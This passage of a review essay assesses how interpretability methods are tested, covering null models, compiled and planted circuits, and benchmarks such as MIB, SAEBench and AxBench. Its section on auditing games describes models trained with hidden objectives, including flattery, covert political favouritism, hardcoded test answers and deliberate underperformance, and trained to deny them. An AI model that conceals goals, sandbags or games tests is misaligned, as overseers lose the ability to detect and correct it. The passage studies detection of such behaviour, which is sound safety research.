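More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks can expose many mismatches. These methods do not help when two explanations predict the same result in every experiment run so far. The paper calls this problem, known as non-identifiability, the root cause of the field's failures.

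It can arise in two ways. Underspecification occurs when the observations are too limited to distinguish between different descriptions, as with the neuron that could stand for "doctor" or for "male". It mainly affects saliency maps, probes and SAEs, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour on its own. It mainly affects ablations and circuits, and researchers can address it by trying more kinds of intervention.

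The network with two nodes that both copy the input X shows how overdetermination affects a circuit. Its output is 1 if A or B is 1. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and comparing its output with the full model's. They can also force a node to 1 and see whether the circuit predicts what the model does:

| | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
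|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits get a perfect score on the usual test, since they also give 0 when X is 0. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both nodes, the only one that predicts every intervention correctly. It also gives no reason to choose between A and B, because they have identical roles. Forcing the nodes to 1 shows which circuit is correct, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do that.

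### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could try a very large number of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the task alone, that had perfect accuracy. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 ways that agreed with their activations.

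They also worked in the other direction. They started with two different algorithms for the task and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no valid explanation.

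The task makes ambiguity likely, because "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and a small part of a network can easily get all four right. Networks trained on up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, so a language model that does thousands of things may be less ambiguous. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

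### Different circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for a subnetwork that could predict who receives the milk in sentences about Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist when the model runs normally.

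Chen and colleagues' results are open to doubt. When they removed either subnetwork from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names. But the model without the first subnetwork still contains nearly all of the second. Either the 96 connections they share are essential, or the second subnetwork does the task only when the rest of the model is switched off. In the latter case, the search may have built a new way of doing the task out of GPT-2's parts. Chen and colleagues also describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 connections, about half as many as they found.

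Circuits can also look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of repeating a sequence of words, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, even when the researchers repeated the extraction with equally common words. But connections from one circuit also helped with the words used to find the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance.

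Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these networks, deleting components had already shown that the rules relied on different components, and the tests found a difference. This makes the result on word frequency more convincing, although the tests could not detect differences within a component.

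Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits greatly overstates their accuracy. Many researchers keep all outgoing connections of the chosen components, including those their search had discarded. This raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore score well because of connections that are not part of the proposed explanation.

Small groups of neurons can be interchangeable too. For the riddles, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons, using activations from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate name. Four neurons were enough to change "Scar" to "Simba" in Qwen3-1.7B. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model had been less sure of its answer,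 though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

### An algorithm that fits every network

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test whether a network follows an algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. Distributed alignment search usually restricts this map to a rotation of activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps.

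Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task. The proof, which covers interventions that use values from other inputs, relies on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
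3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit in the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right outputs.

The "exclusive or" task shows the idea. Suppose the proposed algorithm copies the first input into a variable v and then compares v with the second input. For any network that does the task, a researcher can simply label the activations to suit this algorithm:

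| Inputs | Activation | Label: v, second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | h₁ | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | h₂ | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | h₃ | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | h₄ | 1, 1 | 0 |

To test the algorithm, the researcher runs the network on 0, 0 but takes v from the run on 1, 0. The label becomes 1, 0, which the table translates back into h₃, and the network outputs 1. The algorithm also outputs 1, because it now compares 1 with 0. The outputs match for every other swap too, even if the network solves the task in a different way, because the labels work whenever the four activations differ and the network's original outputs are right. With other algorithms, a swap may produce a label that belongs to no input, but the map can then assign that label any unused activation that leads to the required output.

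Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using a small invertible network, on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm proposed for the sentences about two people had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. The maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. They could also fit it to the two smallest trained models, neither of which had learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

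The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues point out that such a map may amount to extreme overfitting. In a simpler task, one of their three algorithms never did much better than 50% with any map they trained. In the largest model, rotations came close to a perfect fit only after training, and their success roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as it should in a good test. So the usual restricted method still has some value, as long as the network stores the relevant information in a way that a rotation can isolate. Researchers have to assume that it does, and there is evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way.

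The theorem appeared two years and four months after distributed alignment search. But Sutter and colleagues note that the paper introducing the method had already reported above-chance scores on random networks, which was an early warning.

These results show that a claim can pass a demanding test without being the only possible explanation. They also suggest one way testing could be delayed. If researchers don't state that an explanation is supposed to be unique, nobody has a reason to check whether it is. Lin and Liu think that unstated assumptions are usually noticed only when later work finds a failure, but their evidence is a few well-known cases. Most of the failures in the case histories were simpler. Researchers had measured one thing and claimed another, and a comparison with a random network or a text-only baseline was enough to show it. The record therefore doesn't support the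 view that non-identifiability is the underlying problem.

### What happened in brain imaging

Tests came late in brain imaging too, which caused a similar problem. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan in a way that was common at the time. Some parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond. A scan consists of many small cubes called voxels. If a researcher tests 50,000 voxels separately and accepts a false-positive risk of 1 in 1,000 for each, about 50 will seem active by chance.

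Bennett and colleagues wanted researchers to correct for the number of tests, and when they applied this correction to their own scan, the salmon's activity disappeared. *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, explains that this result appeared only in the text, while the famous picture showed the scan before correction. Many people have therefore cited the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable in general.

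In 2016, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols tested the corrections. They analysed scans of people at rest as if the people had been doing a task, so any brain activity linked to the task had to be a false positive. Common software packages produced too many of these. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* reports that the problem was limited to tests based on the size of an active area, and arose only when researchers had set a low threshold for including voxels in it. Tests based on the strongest activity in an area worked well. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, added that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers convert the scans, which the 2016 study had not discussed. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, responded to critics and tried further experimental designs.

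Practice improved, but unevenly. According to *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, three earlier surveys had found that 40.9%, 19% and 6% of studies reported uncorrected results. Among the 388 studies in the new survey, the share was much lower. But of the 270 studies that tested the size of active areas, 53% still used a threshold looser than the recommended 0.001 or did not report one, down from about 61%. Among studies that used FSL, a popular software package with a default threshold of 0.01, about 23% used 0.001 or stricter, up only slightly from 20%. The survey dates from 2018, so practice may have improved since.

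The comparison with interpretability is limited because a standard correction for multiple tests removed the salmon's apparent activity, whereas a probe on a random network can be far more accurate than guessing, and no such correction will change that. But statisticians had known how to correct for multiple tests long before 2009, so in brain imaging, too, much of the delay was in adopting a known remedy. The figures for FSL suggest that software defaults can matter more than published warnings. Something similar may be true of interpretability, where practitioners often choose methods because they are easy to use, though nobody has tested this.

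### The case for exploring first

Some researchers think an early lack of tests is reasonable. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability researchers are still working out the field's goals and should be free to explore without fixed metrics or rules about what counts as a result. If researchers had to design a control before looking at anything, they might never find the phenomena worth testing. Benchmarks can also encourage people to keep refining old ideas.

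Potts has some sympathy for this view. In the notes to the song, Potts argues that interpretability researchers worry more about methods and minor setbacks than people in any other field of AI, though their field is in no worse shape. Researchers who train language models to follow instructions also faced reports that supposed breakthroughs were due to contaminated data, but they carried on and made progress. A year earlier, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) had hoped the field would stay "creative, chaotic" and had also asked for deeper theoretical work. Potts gave examples of analysis that led to better models, such as a 2013 method for visualising image networks, which its inventors used to build a leading classifier.

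Theory also followed practice elsewhere in deep learning, where people found network designs and training methods that worked long before anyone could explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those methods had a clear measure of success, accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that research on explanations has no comparable measure. The 2013 example supports them, because the classifier's accuracy showed that the visualisations had been useful, whether or not they were faithful.

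Potts also worries that a field without benchmarks follows fashion, with well-known groups getting attention for whatever they do while outsiders have to justify every assumption. Potts began in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky presented his Minimalist Program in 1995 as a programme and not yet a theory. More than 30 years later, it still hasn't become a theory. Potts and others created AxBench in a few months on a small budget, so large laboratories could easily afford to build benchmarks for new ideas.

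The critics object to papers that present a hypothesis as a finding, not to exploration itself. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential, Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that aims to understand deep learning scientifically, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes work meant to generate hypotheses.

Researchers can also explore and test within the same project. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra warns that people who study only a finished network can easily invent a story about why it has some property. Saphra and colleagues had noticed that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into distinct groups. They suspected that some runs had become trapped, but the runs in one group might just have been slower. They then looked at several versions saved during training and found that the models most typical of a group became more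 closely tied to it, while some others moved to the better group. According to Saphra, such a check adds very little work.

The argument for exploring before testing is strongest for a new kind of claim, when nobody yet knows what a fair test would be. It is much weaker for a new paper on probes, because researchers have had random encoders as a control since 2018 and control tasks since 2019.

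## Tests that can be built before the claim

Researchers can't finish designing a control until they know the claim, but some tests need so little adapting that they can be ready before the method they will test exists. Researchers can compare any network with randomised copies of itself, build networks with a planted mechanism or behaviour, or agree on a benchmark that scores many methods on the same tasks.

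### Repeating the analysis on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a procedure for any method whose result comes with a score:

1. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record the score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same design but with the relevant parts randomised. These are the null models.
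3. Run the same analysis on every copy, including any training or searching that it involves.
4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, and calculate p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).
5. Report p together with the size of the gap, and with how much the result varies across data, random seeds and settings.

The 1 in the formula stands for the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the network's score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

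Suppose a probe for tense scores 82% on the trained network. If a researcher tests 20 random copies and none reaches 82%, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy reaches it, p is 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, three could reach 82% and p would still be 4/101, or 0.040.

Twenty copies are therefore just enough for a single test, but not for a search through a network. Someone who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests needs a p of 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 copies. The paper's experiments test every layer with 100 copies, so the smallest p they can produce is 0.0099.

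One of these experiments looked for sentiment in BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. As with tense, a probe can rely on single words such as "terrible", even in a random network. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so BERT may well represent sentiment, but these probes couldn't establish that. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

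Rerunning the analysis takes little compute for a probe and a lot for a sparse autoencoder, because each random copy of the network needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of theirs on a high-end graphics processor, so twenty copies would take about ten days.

### Choosing what to randomise

A third experiment in the same paper shows why the choice of null model matters. Earlier research had found that a probe can read a city's location from a language model's activations. The paper repeated this with a small model, Pythia-160M, and compared it with 100 copies that had random layers but kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and after the random layers this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the gap was clear towards the end of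 the network. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, they would have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

| What changes | What stays the same | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights become random | The design and the input text | Training put the property there |
| Only the layers become random | The word embeddings | The layers add to what the embeddings contain |
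| One block becomes random | The rest of the trained network | The result depends on what this block learned |
| The activations are rotated at random | All the information in the layer | Single neurons are special |
| An early checkpoint replaces the finished network | Whatever training had taught by then | The property developed later |

A badly chosen null model can make a good method look worthless. For example, an ordinary linear probe works equally well on rotated activations because it can learn rotated weights, so no such probe would show an advantage over a null model based on rotation. Rotation is suitable for testing claims about single neurons, which is how Bau, Zhou and colleagues used it in 2017.

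Beating a random network is also a weak test. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so a small p-value shows that training contributed to the score but not what it contributed. The network may have learned which words are common or which prompts are ambiguous, and the probe may be using that information. An early checkpoint is often a stricter comparison because it has already learned many of these simple patterns.

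A large p doesn't settle much either, since the score may be too crude, as the average description score for SAE features was.

### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers who build a mechanism into a network can check directly whether a method finds it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that builds transformers from short programs written in RASP, a language for describing the calculations a transformer can do. One example program calculates, at every position in a text, what share of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled transformer, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position. Because the compiler chose the weights, the researchers know exactly what each component does.

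Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they contain no superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the program's variables have to lie at right angles to one another. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. Because trained networks are messier, a method that does well on compiled ones could still fail on them.

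In July 2024, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, published a more realistic collection of 86 transformers. They trained new networks to follow known circuits, 85 of them from compiled programs and one a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The training penalises a network in three situations:

- It gives the wrong output.
- The researchers replace the activation of a component that belongs to the circuit with its value from another input, and the output does not change as the known algorithm predicts.
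- They do the same to a component outside the circuit, and the output changes at all.

The last penalty was a new addition to an existing method. Suppose the network should calculate 3x + 2 in one component. Two other components could add x and −x, which cancel out. The network would pass the first two checks, even though each extra component affects the output.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five automatic ways of finding circuits. They showed that ACDC, which tests and removes connections one by one, beats an alternative that learns which components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). The paper that introduced ACDC had left this comparison unclear.

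Gupta and colleagues also checked how realistic their networks are by ablating the components that ACDC had rejected. The effect on accuracy was closer to the effect in normally trained networks than the effect in compiled networks was. But each network does only one task, so it has too few features for superposition, and they did not use the collection to test SAEs. The training also discourages the kind of backup components that large language models have.

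Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network has learned, but if they force an algorithm on a network, it may not resemble a normal one. Better engineering may not remove this trade-off.

### Auditing games

Researchers can also plant a behaviour without deciding which components will produce it. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in March 2025 with a model that exploited supposed flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Interpretability was only one of the approaches, so the result doesn't show how much it contributed. In another game in 2025, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on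 tests.

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. Their benchmark, from February 2026, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

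With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The agent had ten guesses, which makes success easier, so the differences between tools are more informative than this figure. With the best tool, another model wrote many varied openings and the target model continued them as plain text. This raised success to 58.0% without access to activations.

Results for the five tools that use the model's internals depended on the training:

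- For models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- For models trained on example conversations, again with the weaker training, it stayed at about 34%.
- With the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools than without them.

SAEs helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful attempts from 1 out of 16 to 8 out of 16, though three other tools reached 14 or 15.

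A low score can also result from the agent's mistakes. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE pointed to features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have followed up on those features, so the benchmark measures the tool and the agent together.

### Planted behaviours compared with natural ones

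The four training methods in AuditBench gave very different results, and later work suggests that the problem is general. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others, and the training methods ranked differently on ease of detection from one quirk to the next. Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference, so these gaps were not due to chance.

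The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed them into the data of an original training stage, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise. They were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. Most models with planted quirks acquire them in brief extra training at the end, so benchmarks built on such models may overstate how well tools work.

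Artificial training can also have the opposite effect, because a tool may fail on a model that the training has damaged. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measured this damage in planted models. In 80 models trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about which cars to buy, the quality of ordinary conversation had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's score, and their reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Among 19 models from the study of quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The size of this effect is uncertain because the evidence is only a correlation across a small number of models.

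A test can also be built without planting anything. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and found the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

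Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They compared an agent that saw only the conversation with agents that could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models. This was true of agents from three AI companies, and it remained true when another AI agent spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

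The researchers think these tools do better on planted behaviours because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the agent needs to know whether it had an effect. The tools nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but when an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected the two only 0.6% of the time.

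The tools have little room to show a benefit on this test, because an agent that reads the conversation can often guess the cause without them. The test also excludes steering and patching, which would come too close to running the experiment itself. The tools might still be useful when the cause is not in the text, for example when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't mention it, though their results are hard to check in such cases.

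### MIB

A shared benchmark sets the tasks and metrics in advance, so researchers can't pick the ones that suit their own method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate things inside language models. Some of its test data is private, so nobody can tune a method to it.

One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and measures faithfulness each time. The main score is the distance from perfect faithfulness, averaged across these sizes so that nobody can pick a flattering cut-off. The best score is 0. The benchmark also includes a network trained to follow a known circuit, like those in InterpBench. For this network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one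 outside it, and guessing gives 0.5.

These are some of the results for the indirect-object task:

| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Estimating the effect of each patch from gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaging gradients over several steps | 0.03 | 0.71 |
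| Comparing activations without intervening | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Averaging gradients over several steps did best overall on the benchmark. A random ranking did badly, so a method that ranks no better than chance can't pass this track.

But the two columns rank the other methods differently. Patching each connection separately reproduced GPT-2's behaviour almost perfectly, yet it was worse than guessing at recovering the known circuit. The method that does not intervene recovered the known circuit well but reproduced GPT-2's behaviour poorly. The columns come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues ran the slow patching method on fewer examples, which may explain part of its failure. Still, a circuit can be highly faithful without being the one the network uses, and a benchmark with only the first column would not have shown this.

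The other track tests whether a method can locate a single variable in a model. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1 to get 42, while adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a method has correctly located the "carry", moving its value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer to the first from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

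Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from examples of the variable, did best. Mueller and colleagues also tested whether a model represents the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In Gemma 2 2B, on easy science questions, distributed alignment search averaged 76% across layers, selected individual coordinates of the activation averaged 63%, and selected SAE features averaged 54%. SAE features were generally no better than coordinates on other tasks either. This is a bad result for SAEs because Arora and colleagues consider such coordinates a weak baseline. No method produced convincing evidence of the carry.

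A method that has learned nothing can get a perfect score on parts of this track. If the variable is the answer itself, swapping the entire activation at the right layer transfers the answer along with everything else. On the science questions, full swaps scored 100% at the best layer in both models tested, but only 63% and 68% on average across layers. The average is therefore the better figure for comparing methods. The track would also benefit from a comparison with random networks, where distributed alignment search is known to score above chance.

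### SAEBench and its audit

*SAEBench* (2025) appeared in March 2025 as a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Besides reconstruction and automated descriptions, it includes these measures:

- **Sparse probing:** how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession or a language, from just a few SAE features.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** researchers train a probe on biased data, for example where every doctor is male, then delete the SAE features that indicate gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
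- **Targeted probe perturbation:** researchers delete the features that matter most to a probe for one profession and measure whether this harms that probe more than the probes for other professions.
- **RAVEL:** researchers use SAE features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

Fourteen months later, Chanin (2026) evaluated the tests themselves in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training four SAEs and scoring each one 28 times during training. When the procedure deleted the 500 most relevant features, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell as training went on. Anyone who relied on these scores would conclude that SAEs get worse with more training.

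Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. SAEs that recovered those features better tended to score lower on spurious correlation removal, again when the procedure deleted many features.

Several scores depended heavily on chance. Chanin measured the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted features, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.083 for a single comparison to be meaningful. For the best version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, the necessary difference was 0.008. Chanin then compared four similar SAE designs, training each from three starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated the designs, and on many of the others each starting point produced a different winner.

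Even when a benchmark's scores are repeatable, an SAE can score well for the wrong reason. On sparse probing, SAEs with random, frozen directions scored within a few points of fully trained ones. A benchmark is itself a claim that a higher score means a better method, and tests of this claim also lagged behind it. The comparison with frozen SAEs appeared eleven months after *SAEBench*, and Chanin's audit appeared three months after that.

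### What these tests would have caught

A random network would have exposed several of the best-known failures as soon as the method existed:

| Claim | Test that could have exposed it | First possible | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation explains what a network has learned | Random weights | December 2014 | October 2018 |
| Accurate probes show what training taught the network | Random weights | October 2016 | 2018 |
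| A direction that changes the output normally carries the signal | Random weights in one layer | March 2023 | November 2023 |
| High description scores show that SAE features were learned | Random weights | September 2023 | October 2023 |
| A reader's answers come from the activations | Planted facts | January 2024 | September 2025 |

The gain would have been almost four years for guided backpropagation, but only a month for SAEs.

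These dates hold only if researchers would have chosen the right comparison, which is easier in hindsight. Makelov and colleagues' result, for instance, depended on randomising a single MLP layer rather than all of GPT-2. For methods that describe activations in words, the most useful comparison was a language model given only the text, rather than a random network.

Random networks could not have exposed causal tracing's failure to predict where edits would work, because they store no facts to trace or edit. A network with a fact planted in a known layer could have shown whether edits also succeed in other layers. But *Tracr*, which introduced a way to build networks with known mechanisms, came out in January 2023, the same month that Hase and colleagues published their test on real models. Planted networks also would not have revealed self-repair unless someone had thought to plant a backup.

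Compiled networks might be more useful for finding mistakes in code, such as the faulty head ablations in Huang's audit. The researcher knows which head performs the computation, so deleting it with faulty code would probably have given a visibly wrong result. This check takes little time and has been possible since 2023.

Benchmarks came too late for most of the cases. InterpBench appeared 20 months after the indirect-object circuit, MIB more than two years after it, and SAEBench a year and a half after the first SAE papers. These benchmarks are better at ranking methods of a familiar type than at exposing a new kind of false claim. Natural language autoencoders, for example, don't fit either track of MIB because they neither rank connections nor locate a variable.

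Models with planted behaviours are more flexible, because an auditor can use any tool on them. Such models already existed when natural language autoencoders came out in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test their autoencoders on a model that other researchers had built with a hidden objective the year before, and AuditBench had been available for three months.

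## Practical tasks and research rules as ways to close the gap

Most of the tests so far compare an explanation with a random network, a planted mechanism or another interpretability method. With a practical task, researchers can compare it with whatever an engineer would use instead. Someone who wants a language model to write about baseball can ask it to, so a "baseball" direction in its activations should offer something that prompting doesn't. Researchers can make this comparison as soon as a method exists, without knowing what happens inside the model. They can also change how they plan, report and review their work, so that fewer claims appear without a test.

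### Steering and detection in AxBench

SAE steering became well known in 2024, when Anthropic researchers used a feature to make Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared it with ordinary ways of controlling a model. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer that they took from automated descriptions of SAE features. Each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was

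score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with three scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Pushing a concept so hard that the model stops making sense therefore doesn't improve the overall score.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

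| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
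| Word counts, without the model | not tested | 0.914 |

SAE steering scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, which is more evidence that a direction can be useful for detecting a concept without controlling it.

The detection scores are less informative than they look, because counting words did almost as well as the best methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote many of those that didn't, so a classifier could do fairly well by recognising which model wrote a text.

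The steering result also depends on the descriptions of the SAE features. If a description is wrong, the feature can't produce the concept, whereas the trained methods learn from examples of that concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores. Using labelled examples to choose the features instead raised detection to 0.917 but left steering at 0.157.

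Four months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reported in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that most of the gap closes if researchers choose features by their influence on the model's output. They found that the texts that activate a feature, which are the usual basis for describing it, were a poor guide to how well it steers.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automated descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users label their own posts. They looked for features that were active mainly in posts with a particular tag, dropped those with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting.

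That isn't quite a draw with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's old score, which came from different concepts. Prompting also did better on their new concepts than on the old ones. They had also picked concepts for which the SAE had a good feature. Some SAE features steer well, but the SAE may not have a good feature for the particular concept an engineer needs.

### Classifiers built on SAE features

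If SAE features correspond to concepts, a classifier using a few of them should need less data and be less affected by misleading data than one using raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

The researchers imagined a practitioner who has five standard types of classifier, picks the one that does best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data. They then added classifiers based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the options. If SAEs are useful, the practitioner's average test score should go up. This is a stricter comparison than counting the tasks on which an SAE wins, because with enough tasks and settings an SAE will win some by luck.

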